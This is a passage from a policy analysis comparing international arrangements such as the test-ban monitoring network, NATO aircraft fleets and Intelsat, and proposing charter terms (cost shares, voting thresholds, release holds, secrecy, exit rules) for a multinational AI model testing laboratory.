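After an inspection, the Council would consider whether the country had broken the treaty. The conference of all members could then suspend the country's rights under the treaty, recommend joint measures or take the matter to the United Nations. Each country therefore judges for itself what an event was, but members would respond to a proven breach collectively.

None of this is available yet, because the treaty enters into force only when 44 named countries, all of which had nuclear reactors in the 1990s, have ratified it. China, Egypt, Iran, Israel, Russia and the United States have signed but not ratified, and India, North Korea and Pakistan have not signed. Each of the 44 therefore holds a veto over the whole treaty, and the Executive Council does not yet exist. For now, the CTBTO can only practise inspections. Namibia was due to host its next full exercise in 2026, the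 first since 2014.

### Why the network runs without the treaty

In November 1996 the signatories created the Preparatory Commission by a separate resolution that needed no ratifications. The resolution lets the Commission build the network, operate it provisionally and bill the members for it. Because some states whose ratification the treaty requires have not ratified it, members cannot carry out inspections, but they still receive the network's data.

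Russia withdrew its ratification of the test-ban treaty in 2023, which raised the number of ratifications still needed for it to enter into force from eight to nine. Russia remained a signatory, so it kept its seat in the Commission and still had to pay its contributions. In 2025 the CTBTO was renewing equipment at three Russian stations, in Norilsk, Peleduy and Bilibino, and it trained Russian operators at Dubna. That year it also certified an infrasound station in China, which has never ratified the treaty. Both governments probably value the data from other countries' stations and might lose access to it if they closed their own.

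A host that switched off its stations could harm some kinds of evidence more than others. Losing a few seismic stations would not have hidden the 2017 test, because 131 of them recorded it. But radioactive gas drifts with the wind and may reach only one or two stations, and in 2017 the important one was in Russia.

### Who pays and who votes

The CTBTO's 2025 budget was $139.3 million, counting one euro as one dollar. Members share the cost according to the United Nations scale, which is based mainly on national income, with an adjustment because not every UN member has signed the treaty. The UN scale for 2025–27 sets 22% for the United States, about 20% for China and 0.001% for the poorest countries. At those rates, the United States would pay roughly $31 million and the smallest payers $1,400, though each country has one vote.

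The Commission tries to decide by consensus. If that fails, the chair postpones the vote for 24 hours to allow more bargaining, and then two thirds of the members present and voting can decide a matter of substance. The member that pays the most therefore has no formal veto over the budget, though it can withhold its payments.

A state that has not paid in full within 365 days of receiving its bill loses its vote until it pays, unless the Commission accepts that the cause was beyond the state's control. The United States lost its vote in May 2007. It owed $38 million, and officials warned that the CTBTO could not complete the network without the money and that other countries might copy the Americans, according to The Washington Times (2007). If the treaty entered into force, members would lose their votes only when they owed two full years' contributions.

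Losing its vote is a weak penalty for a large country in debt to the organization, because it is one vote among 187 in a body that prefers consensus. The rule does not cut off the debtor's access to the network's data. Doing so would hurt more, but the debtor could retaliate by withholding data from its own stations.

Payments have recently worsened. By the end of 2025, members had paid about 84% of that year's contributions, compared with about 95% of the dollar portion a year earlier. If the CTBTO billed them for the whole budget, the shortfall was about $22 million, which one or two large payers could account for. CTBTO's *Status of Assessed Contributions* (2026) lists 94 states that had paid that year's bill in full by 26 July 2026 and 27 that had paid in part, including China and Russia. The United States was on neither list, though it may have paid later.

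The members kept the 2026 budget at the same $139.3 million, with no allowance for inflation. They also gave up $12.4 million of an earlier cash surplus, mostly to maintain stations. The extra money helps, but in 2025 the CTBTO had to make urgent purchases for 18 stations that had failed or were at risk of failing, and much of the equipment is near the end of its life. So far, late payment and ageing equipment seem to endanger the network more than the missing ratifications do.

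Countries outside the treaty also benefit. Germany has called the network a "smoke detector" whose earthquake and tsunami warnings help all countries, whether or not they have signed, according to Reaching Critical Will's *The Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty Languishes Amidst Geopolitical Standoffs*. Members have tolerated this free-riding, presumably because sharing a warning costs them almost nothing.

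### What an AI laboratory could not copy

Although North Korea never signed the treaty, 36 stations detected its 2017 test almost at once, because seismic waves cross borders without anyone's consent. But a laboratory can examine an unreleased AI model only if the developer hands it over and the developer's government allows it, as the American holds of 2026 showed. The comparison with nuclear monitoring works better for models that anyone can download, because no government can keep those from the testers.

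The stations also record explosions after they happen, whereas a government that can veto a deployment needs evidence beforehand. If a developer delivers a model late, the owners may have to decide without testing it, but a country cannot hide an explosion through a similar delay.

CTBTO members also agree on what they are looking for. An event either was a nuclear explosion or was not, and enough radioactive xenon in the air can settle the question. By contrast, how dangerous an AI model is depends on who uses it and how hard the testers try. National institutes got different scores from the same model even on school mathematics.

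Sharing the raw evidence would be harder still. A recording of a shock wave doesn't help anyone build a bomb, so the CTBTO can send it to 187 governments. The owners of an AI laboratory could not share the record of a successful cyberattack so widely, so some governments might have to judge a model from a summary they could not check.

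## The cases compared, and terms for a shared AI testing facility

The nuclear-test network leaves each government to judge the evidence for itself, while the Eurofighter partners could stop one another's sales. The table compares these arrangements with the others.

| Case | Who owns the asset | Who pays | Who decides on use | What one refusal stops | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint tests by AI institutes | Each government owns its institute | Each pays for its own work | Each institute | That institute's part | Three published exercises; no release depended on them |
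| American holds on AI models | The developers | The developers | In practice, the US government | Foreign access, and in June 2026 everyone's | Two models went offline for at least two weeks |
| EU approval of modified crops | The EU runs the assessing agency | EU budget, roughly by national income | States by qualified majority, then the Commission | Planting in the refusing state | 17 states opted out completely; one crop still grows, mainly in Spain |
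| EU supervision of AI | The EU runs the AI Office | EU budget | Mostly the Commission | Sales of a high-risk system in one state, until the Commission rules | Almost no record yet |
| NATO radar aircraft | 16 allies jointly | Agreed percentages | All 32 allies by consensus | The mission, or only the refuser's crew members | Flew over Libya without Germans |
| Shared C-17s | 12 countries jointly | By declared flying hours | Each country, for its own hours | The refuser's crew on that flight | Still has twelve members |
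| European Air Transport Command | Each state owns its aircraft | Members repay flights with flights | The command, within national limits | Use of that state's aircraft | Over 20,000 hours exchanged in 2010–15 |
| NATO force in Afghanistan | Each state commands its troops | Mostly the states that sent them | NATO commanders, within national limits | Use of that state's troops | Fought for over a decade, with some late or missing help |
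| EU battlegroups | States on duty | Mostly the states on duty | All member states, unanimously | The whole deployment | Never deployed |
| Eurofighter exports | Four countries build it together | The buyer | The seller, if its partners agree | The sale | Saudi order blocked for over five years |
| Nuclear-test monitoring | Hosts own the stations; members share the data centre | UN scale, based mainly on income | Each government judges the data | Data from the refuser's stations | Detected the 2017 North Korean test at once |

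Eleven cases are too few for statistical analysis, and governments designed them for very different purposes. But three patterns stand out, though each has exceptions that matter for a laboratory.

### Refusals that bind only the refuser

When a government could refuse only for itself, the others usually carried on. The C-17s kept flying, and NATO fought in Afghanistan with restricted contingents. When one government could stop everyone, the battlegroups were not deployed and the Saudi order for Typhoons stalled.

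NATO's radar aircraft don't fit this pattern. Any of the 32 allies can block a mission, yet the fleet has flown for decades. Most of its work is uncontroversial, and an ally that objects can withdraw its own crews instead of blocking the mission, as Germany did over Libya. Genetically modified crops don't fit either. States won the right to ban growing them on their own territory, but they kept their votes on EU-wide approval, and the EU still approved no new crop for cultivation.

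A narrow refusal can also have wider effects than intended, as happened when the American order of June 2026 forced Anthropic to switch its models off for everyone.

The pattern may depend as much on the assets being shared as on the rules. Finland loses nothing when Norway flies a C-17 to Mali, so neither country needed a veto over the other. Governments easily give up a general veto when their partners' choices can't hurt them, but a partner's choice to deploy a model that can attack water pumps from abroad could. If each owner of a shared laboratory could refuse only for itself, the laboratory might be used as heavily as the C-17s, or the governments that feel most exposed might never join.

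### Charges tied to use

A country that buys no C-17 hours gets no flights, which leaves little room for free-riding. But payments for hours didn't cover the cost of accidents or a replacement fleet, so members had to fund those separately or leave them unfunded.

Charging the user works only when the user gets the benefit, which was not true of the states on duty in the battlegroups. A test that one owner requests and all five owners read is more like a battlegroup than a cargo flight, because the benefit does not go only to the owner that requested it.

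Intelsat, which set up the first global satellite communications system in the 1960s, shared common costs among its members. They invested capital, earned a return on it, and paid separately for the service they used, according to Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025). This was possible because satellite communication was a business. A testing laboratory could earn money by charging developers, but it would then depend on the companies whose products it judges.

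The nuclear-test network charges its members according to their income, so no member can lower its bill by pretending not to need the data, although members can still pay late.

### Scarce inputs

A member that supplies something the others can't replace can stop a shared asset under any voting rule. American pilots had this power in the first years of the C-17 programme, as did German makers of Typhoon parts. The United States ended NATO's purchase of a new radar aircraft by withdrawing, without a vote.

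A government loses this power when others can replace what it withholds, as they did when Germany withdrew its radar crews over Libya. A government can also hold a scarce input and choose not to use it as leverage. Russia, for example, kept running the station whose air samples mattered most after the 2017 North Korean test, perhaps because it values what it gets in return.

States without frontier developers may have scarce inputs too. *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race* (Winter-Levy, 2026) recommends that they look for chokepoints in the AI supply chain, because such leverage would help in almost every future it considers. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) lists several: chipmaking machines from the Netherlands, chip factories in Taiwan, researchers in Britain and Canada, and cheap electricity in Canada, France and Scandinavia. If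 the Netherlands were one of the laboratory's five owners, it could threaten to delay machines when Washington delayed a model. Carrying out the threat would harm the Netherlands, and Belfield doubts that East Asian allies could easily do without American military protection.

### A facility with five owners

Suppose the laboratory costs 100 a year. The owners split 40% of the bill by income share, which is each owner's part of the five countries' combined national income, and 60% by use share, which is each owner's part of the testing days that owners request.

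| Owner | Income share | Use share | Yearly payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50 | 30 | 38 |
| B | 25 | 30 | 28 |
| C | 15 | 20 | 18 |
| D | 5 | 10 | 8 |
| E | 5 | 10 | 8 |

Owner A pays 40% of 50, which is 20, and 60% of 30, which is 18. Because the total cost is 100, the first two columns also show what each owner would pay if the owners split the bill only by income or only by use.

Billing by income alone is simple, and nobody saves money by asking for fewer tests. But A would pay half the cost for less than a third of the work, and would probably ask for more control in return. Billing by use alone would charge D and E twice their share of income and leave nobody responsible for fixed costs such as guards, secure computers and a core staff.

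The mixture follows how costs arise. In *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development*, Abecassis, Barry and colleagues (2025) argue for pooling the cost of training a model because it stays the same however many people use the model, while the cost of running it grows with the number of users in each country. Testing costs have a similar structure, although 40 per cent may be too low for the fixed part. In the C-17 programme, only about a fifth of the running budget rises with flying.

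Some free-riding would still be possible. If E stopped requesting tests but kept reading the reports, its bill would fall from 8 to 2. If the laboratory's costs stayed the same, the other four would cover the missing 6, and A's bill would rise to 40. The owners could set a minimum use share, as the C-17 members did with flying hours. Better still, they could pay for tests of every new frontier model from the income part and charge for use only when an owner wants something for itself, such as a test in its own language.

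If a decision needs at least three owners who together hold 65% of the income weight, A can block everything, because the others hold only 50%. To pass a decision, A needs at least two partners, including B or C, since A, D and E reach only 60%. B and C can block a decision together, but neither can do so alone.

Changing the basis of the weights changes A's position less than one might expect.

| Votes weighted by | A's weight | The other four together | Can A block alone? |
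|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 50 | 50 | Yes |
| Payment | 38 | 62 | Yes |
| Use | 30 | 70 | No |

There is a fair argument for letting A block the budget, since it pays more than anyone else. If A left and the costs stayed the same, B's bill would rise from 28 to about 46, so A would have a strong informal veto even without a formal one. The argument for letting A block the choice of tests is much weaker, especially if A is home to a large developer.

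Intelsat's members had the same difficulty with a dominant partner. The United States began with about 60% of the votes, and the rules guaranteed it would always keep more than half. Important decisions needed American support plus another 12.5% of the votes, so the Americans had to win over at least some Europeans. For budgets, contracts and launches, the extra requirement fell to 8.5% if the members had not agreed after 60 days. Canada, Australia and Japan together held exactly 8.5%, so the Europeans alone could delay such a decision but not stop it. According to Forethought, the members took most decisions unanimously anyway. An agreement that took effect in 1973 capped the American share at 40%.

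The laboratory's owners could also lower the threshold over time. If it dropped from 65 to 60 after 60 days, A, D and E could pass a budget that B and C opposed. A would keep its veto, because the other four could outvote it only if the threshold dropped to 50. A falling threshold can therefore strengthen the largest owner by weakening the other owners' power to block.

### How published proposals treat a refusal

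Published plans for joint AI bodies are mostly about building powerful models or preventing others from building them, but their designers still had to decide what a single government could block.

In *Part III* of a series on hardware-enabled guarantees, Aarne and Petrie (2025) discuss giving states a "mutual veto". The guarantees would come from a secure processor on each AI chip, which could prove what the chip had computed or block forbidden work. In the simplest version, each bloc of states could disable much of the others' AI computing by refusing to renew the chips' operating licences. A narrower version would cover only training runs that push the frontier, or large new deployments. Aarne and Petrie don't expect states to use the veto regularly. It is meant to give states that are behind more leverage to persuade the leaders to slow down or share technology.

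They also consider a system in which the chips enforce common rules. Every major state or bloc would have to sign each new set of rules, which would expire after, for example, three months. If the states couldn't agree on the next set, a majority could extend the old one, so that no single state could shut down everyone's chips by refusing to sign, though two of three signatories could still put pressure on the third. Aarne and Petrie also point out that the state most tolerant of risk decides how cautious the system is when everyone must agree to a new restriction, while the most cautious state decides when everyone must agree to a release.

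*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty that would ban the largest training runs. The treaty's Executive Council would at first have two members, the United States and China. They would take new decisions by consensus, and either could veto decisions of the technical body that runs the agreement. The head of that body could tighten some limits immediately if waiting would be dangerous, but the change would lapse after 30 days without the Council's approval. The Council's members would pay the regular budget on a scale they set.

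Such a small Council could act quickly, and no agreement of this kind would work without both countries. But either country could undo an emergency limit after a month, and other states could take part in Council debates only by invitation. Scher and colleagues accept that governments do not yet have the political will for such a treaty.

Belfield proposes that the United States, its allies and private companies build frontier models together. Belfield considers consensus, one vote per state, and votes weighted by money, and argues that each could cause gridlock or leave the United States outvoted. Belfield therefore expects the US government to decide after consulting its allies, who could withdraw if they disliked the decision. Being able to withdraw would give the allies real influence only while the project needed their chips, researchers or energy.

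Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) gives the allies formal votes. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, here means AI that can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people. The United States would hold 52% of the shares, the other eight founders would together hold 15%, and the rest would be set aside for other countries and investors. A simple majority would settle most questions, so the United States could usually decide alone. Deploying a model would require two thirds of the votes and the agreement of two thirds of the founders. The United States could therefore block a deployment by itself, as could any four of the eight smaller founders together.

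The plan also includes physical vetoes, because the United States might ignore the formal ones. Leaders of every founding country would have switches to shut down the data centres. If the technology allowed it, each founder would hold part of the encrypted model, and two thirds of them would have to cooperate to unlock it. These measures would make it harder for the United States to seize the project, but a single government could misuse a switch or lose control of it to an intruder.

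Middle powers have less detailed plans. Abecassis and colleagues warn against lengthy consensus procedures and want appointed managers to run the project under the members' supervision. They would let the founding states decide whether to license the models, run them centrally or release them. The Centre for Future Generations, a think tank, proposes a European project in which expert boards, including one on scaling and deployment, would advise and member countries would keep ultimate control. The members would still have to decide what happens when they disagree.

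ECFR's *Capability club* (2026) proposes that other middle powers pay for access to Europe's planned AI computing centres. It argues that most of them are not currently interested in joint governance and that cooperation should begin with development. Owners of a testing laboratory could hardly leave governance for later, because they would be paying for evidence on which to base decisions. Britain has started by cooperating on testing. In April 2026 its technology secretary, Liz Kendall, announced that it would work with France, Germany, Canada and others on AI security (Reuters, *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says*, 2026).

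### Choosing tests and getting the models

The laboratory's charter must first settle who chooses the tests. If the owners vote on each test, they can control costs, but under the 65% rule A could block an awkward test of its own company's model. If any owner can order a test, a worried minority can always get evidence, but a government could abuse that right to tie up a foreign rival's model for weeks.

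The owners could instead approve a common programme once a year and let any two of them add a test, which would count towards those two owners' shares of use. No owner could veto a test, but one that objected could keep its own staff out. If no country supplied more than a fifth of any team, the work could usually continue without them.

The owners should also agree beforehand on how to set up a model and score its answers. The AI Security Institute describes joint guidance by national institutes that covers both, along with how hard testers should work to bring out a model's abilities and what logs they should keep. Testers also need to know whether they are examining the bare model or the product with its safeguards. A government worried that thieves could steal a model and remove its safeguards needs tests of the bare model, while a health ministry buying a chatbot needs tests of the product.

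A second, independent test is the best protection against an error that misleads all five governments. If the owners set aside 10 of the 100 for repeat tests, D and E would each pay 0.8. Repeat tests take staff away from testing new models, so the owners might repeat only the tests whose results would change a release decision.

Getting the models is harder, because a developer's government can forbid delivery even if the contract requires it. If the five countries banned the sale of untested models, developers would have a strong reason to cooperate, but those countries would lose access to some useful products.

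CEPA warns that companies could face a patchwork of overlapping national tests. A single laboratory would spare them some of this testing if five governments accepted its report. Some of the companies' employees might also welcome outside pressure. According to BetaKit's *AI experts want a middle-power coalition to set safety guardrails* (2026), a policy advocate told an event that staff at several leading American companies wanted middle powers to "step up to the plate". The account is second-hand, and those employees probably don't decide which models their companies hand over for testing.

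An owner that is home to a developer should promise to tell the others if it delays delivery of a model, and to give a date when the delay will end. That wouldn't force it to deliver, but the other owners would know that a government, not the company, was causing the delay. The owners should also agree that an early access deal for one of them covers the laboratory too. Otherwise the owner with the best connections in Washington could get the models on its own and lose interest in working with the rest.

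### Secrecy, dissent and publication

If every owner gets the full record of every test, each can check the conclusions and repair its own systems. But five governments would then hold the record of any successful attack, and thieves would target the least careful one. If only the host country keeps the record, the other owners pay for conclusions they have to take on trust.

A reading room would be a reasonable compromise. Each owner could send a few cleared engineers to study the full record at the laboratory without taking copies home. When a test revealed a flaw in equipment that an owner uses, the laboratory would send that owner what it needed for repairs. This would be slower than sending files to everyone, and D and E might struggle to find enough cleared engineers.

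Some designers would tie each country's access to how much it pays. Belfield compares the allied project to the F-35 fighter programme, where a country's contribution determines its tier, and its tier determines how much technology it receives and when. Tiers encourage larger payments and limit how many people see the most sensitive material. But it would be a mistake for a testing laboratory to tier its warnings, because a small country that pays little may have the most vulnerable water system. The owners could still reserve extra testing time for those who pay more.

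The owners would also need to decide how the laboratory reports its findings when the testers disagree. A single agreed text carries more weight with courts and trading partners, but any owner could weaken a finding by refusing to sign. The laboratory could publish only measurements, as the nuclear-test network does, and leave the conclusions to governments. That avoids disputes over wording but is less useful to a ministry without experts to interpret the measurements.

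The best solution is probably one report with signed dissents. A dissenting tester would have to name the measurement or assumption in dispute and sign as an individual, not for a government. A reasoned dissent would help a state that refuses a model, since the joint assessment could otherwise count against that state, as a joint assessment did in the WTO case over genetically modified crops. A government might press its staff to dissent in favour of its home company, so the charter should forbid owners to instruct testers or punish them for their findings.

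Publishing the facility's findings lets outsiders find errors and warns countries that have no laboratory. It can also help attackers and reduces the incentive to join. A short public summary would largely avoid both problems, because it would omit attack methods and give away little of what the owners pay for, such as repair details, choice of tests and early results.

The laboratory could publish a summary 30 days after its report, or on the day the model goes on sale if that comes first. Any owner could ask for one delay of 30 days, for example to repair a flaw, and a longer delay would need a vote. The developer could correct factual errors but not stop publication. Without a deadline, the host or the largest owner could suppress an embarrassing result by repeatedly postponing publication.

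### Refusing a model

Each owner should keep the right to refuse a model in its own territory. This affects the others little, and few governments would join without it. Refusing a model doesn't protect a country from an attack launched with it elsewhere, so the charter also has to specify whether anyone can stop a release in all five countries.

A general veto for each owner would give the most exposed state the protection it wants, but it would also stop many releases. If each of the five owners independently approved nine models in ten, all five would approve only 59% of them. If it took two refusals to stop a release, 92% would go ahead. Governments that read the same report won't decide independently, so the difference between the two rules would be smaller. Even so, a single government could use its veto to bargain over something unrelated.

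The laboratory would be simpler to run without a general veto, and its owners would rarely quarrel over a model. But the state with the vulnerable pumps might stay out and fund its own institute instead.

A temporary hold is a possible compromise. Any owner could object to a release within 14 days of the laboratory's report. The objection would keep the model out of all five countries for up to 30 days, then lapse unless a second owner supported it. The worried government would get time to repair its pumps, but it could not block a model alone beyond day 44. The draft by Scher and colleagues sets the same 30-day limit on emergency changes. A much longer hold would often amount to a ban, since the next model may arrive within months.

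If a second owner agreed, the hold could continue for 90 days, and the two could renew it only if a third joined them. Three of the five owners could then keep a model out of all five countries, even if A, the largest payer, opposed it. A might insist on counting income weight as well, which would let it end any hold on its own company's models. The owners would have to settle the voting rule before signing, because after the first dispute every government would know which rule suited it.

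An owner that refused only for itself would not need to give reasons. EU states can demand, without explanation, that a company leave their territory out of a crop's approval, which avoids arguments about pretexts. An owner that places a hold on all five should name the harm that could cross borders and the test result that supports its claim. If the evidence includes secret intelligence, the objecting government could show it to one cleared official from each of the other owners. If it won't, it could still refuse for its own territory but could not delay the others.

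The crop cases also suggest a rule that an owner that has refused a model at home should not vote on whether the others may use it, unless it claims that their use would harm it. Without this rule, a government could keep a product out of its own country and still obstruct its neighbours without political consequences.

The testing period should start only when the laboratory has the model and the access it needs, because otherwise a developer could use up the time by withholding them. If the testers need longer, the owners could extend the period once by an ordinary vote. If testing is still unfinished after that, the default must be release or refusal. Release would reward a developer whose model is hard to test, while refusal would reward an owner that withholds staff from the laboratory. The owners could choose refusal for models whose developers had withheld access and release for all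 others.

Models already on sale need their own rule, because some dangers appear only after release. If withdrawing a model required every owner's agreement, the most permissive owner could block it. Instead, two owners could be allowed to suspend a model for 30 days while the laboratory tested it again. A mistaken suspension would harm customers, as one harmed Anthropic's in June 2026, so hospitals and other essential users should have time to switch to something else unless the model itself is attacking them.

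### Arrears and exit

In the nuclear-test network, a member loses its vote if it has not paid a bill in full within a year. If the laboratory used the same penalty and A stopped paying, the remaining weights would add up to only 50, so no decision could reach 65. If the owners recalculated the weights among the other four, B would hold 50% and could block everything, as A could before. The charter would need a different threshold for periods when an owner has lost its vote, perhaps any three of the four paying owners.

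Cutting off reports would hurt a debtor more than losing a vote. After 90 days the laboratory could stop running tests the debtor requests, and after 180 it could close the reading room to the debtor's staff. It would be reckless, though, to withhold an urgent warning about a power grid. A debtor that controls access to the best models could retaliate by holding them back, so the owners should keep enough money in reserve to run the laboratory through a dispute. A reserve of 38 would cover A's payment for a year, and adding 9.5 a year to the budget would build it in four years. Finance ministries dislike leaving money idle, but without a reserve A could threaten to close the laboratory just by paying late.

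Governments are easier to persuade to join if leaving costs little, but high exit costs protect the members who stay. The C-17 members chose to protect those who stay by making a departing state cover the direct costs of its withdrawal. For the laboratory, two years' notice might be enough, with the departing member paying its full contribution in the first year and half in the second. If A left on these terms, it would pay a further 57 in total, and the others would have time to find a new member or cut the programme.

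An owner that left would still be bound by secrecy and would have to return any documents, although its staff would remember what they had read. It should lose its right to new reports on the day it stopped paying. The owners could begin with a short-term agreement and a set date for renegotiating it, as Intelsat's members did. To start quickly, the United States accepted that the later terms would be less favourable to it. A testing laboratory might set its first period at three years, since AI is changing too fast to fix a sensible budget for longer.

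The host's departure would be the most disruptive, because the building, the secure computers and perhaps the stored models are in its territory. The owners could reduce the damage by owning the equipment jointly, keeping encrypted copies of the tests and records in a second country, and requiring a longer notice period from the host. A second site would cost more and give thieves another target, but it could do the repeat tests in ordinary years and take over the laboratory's work if the host left.
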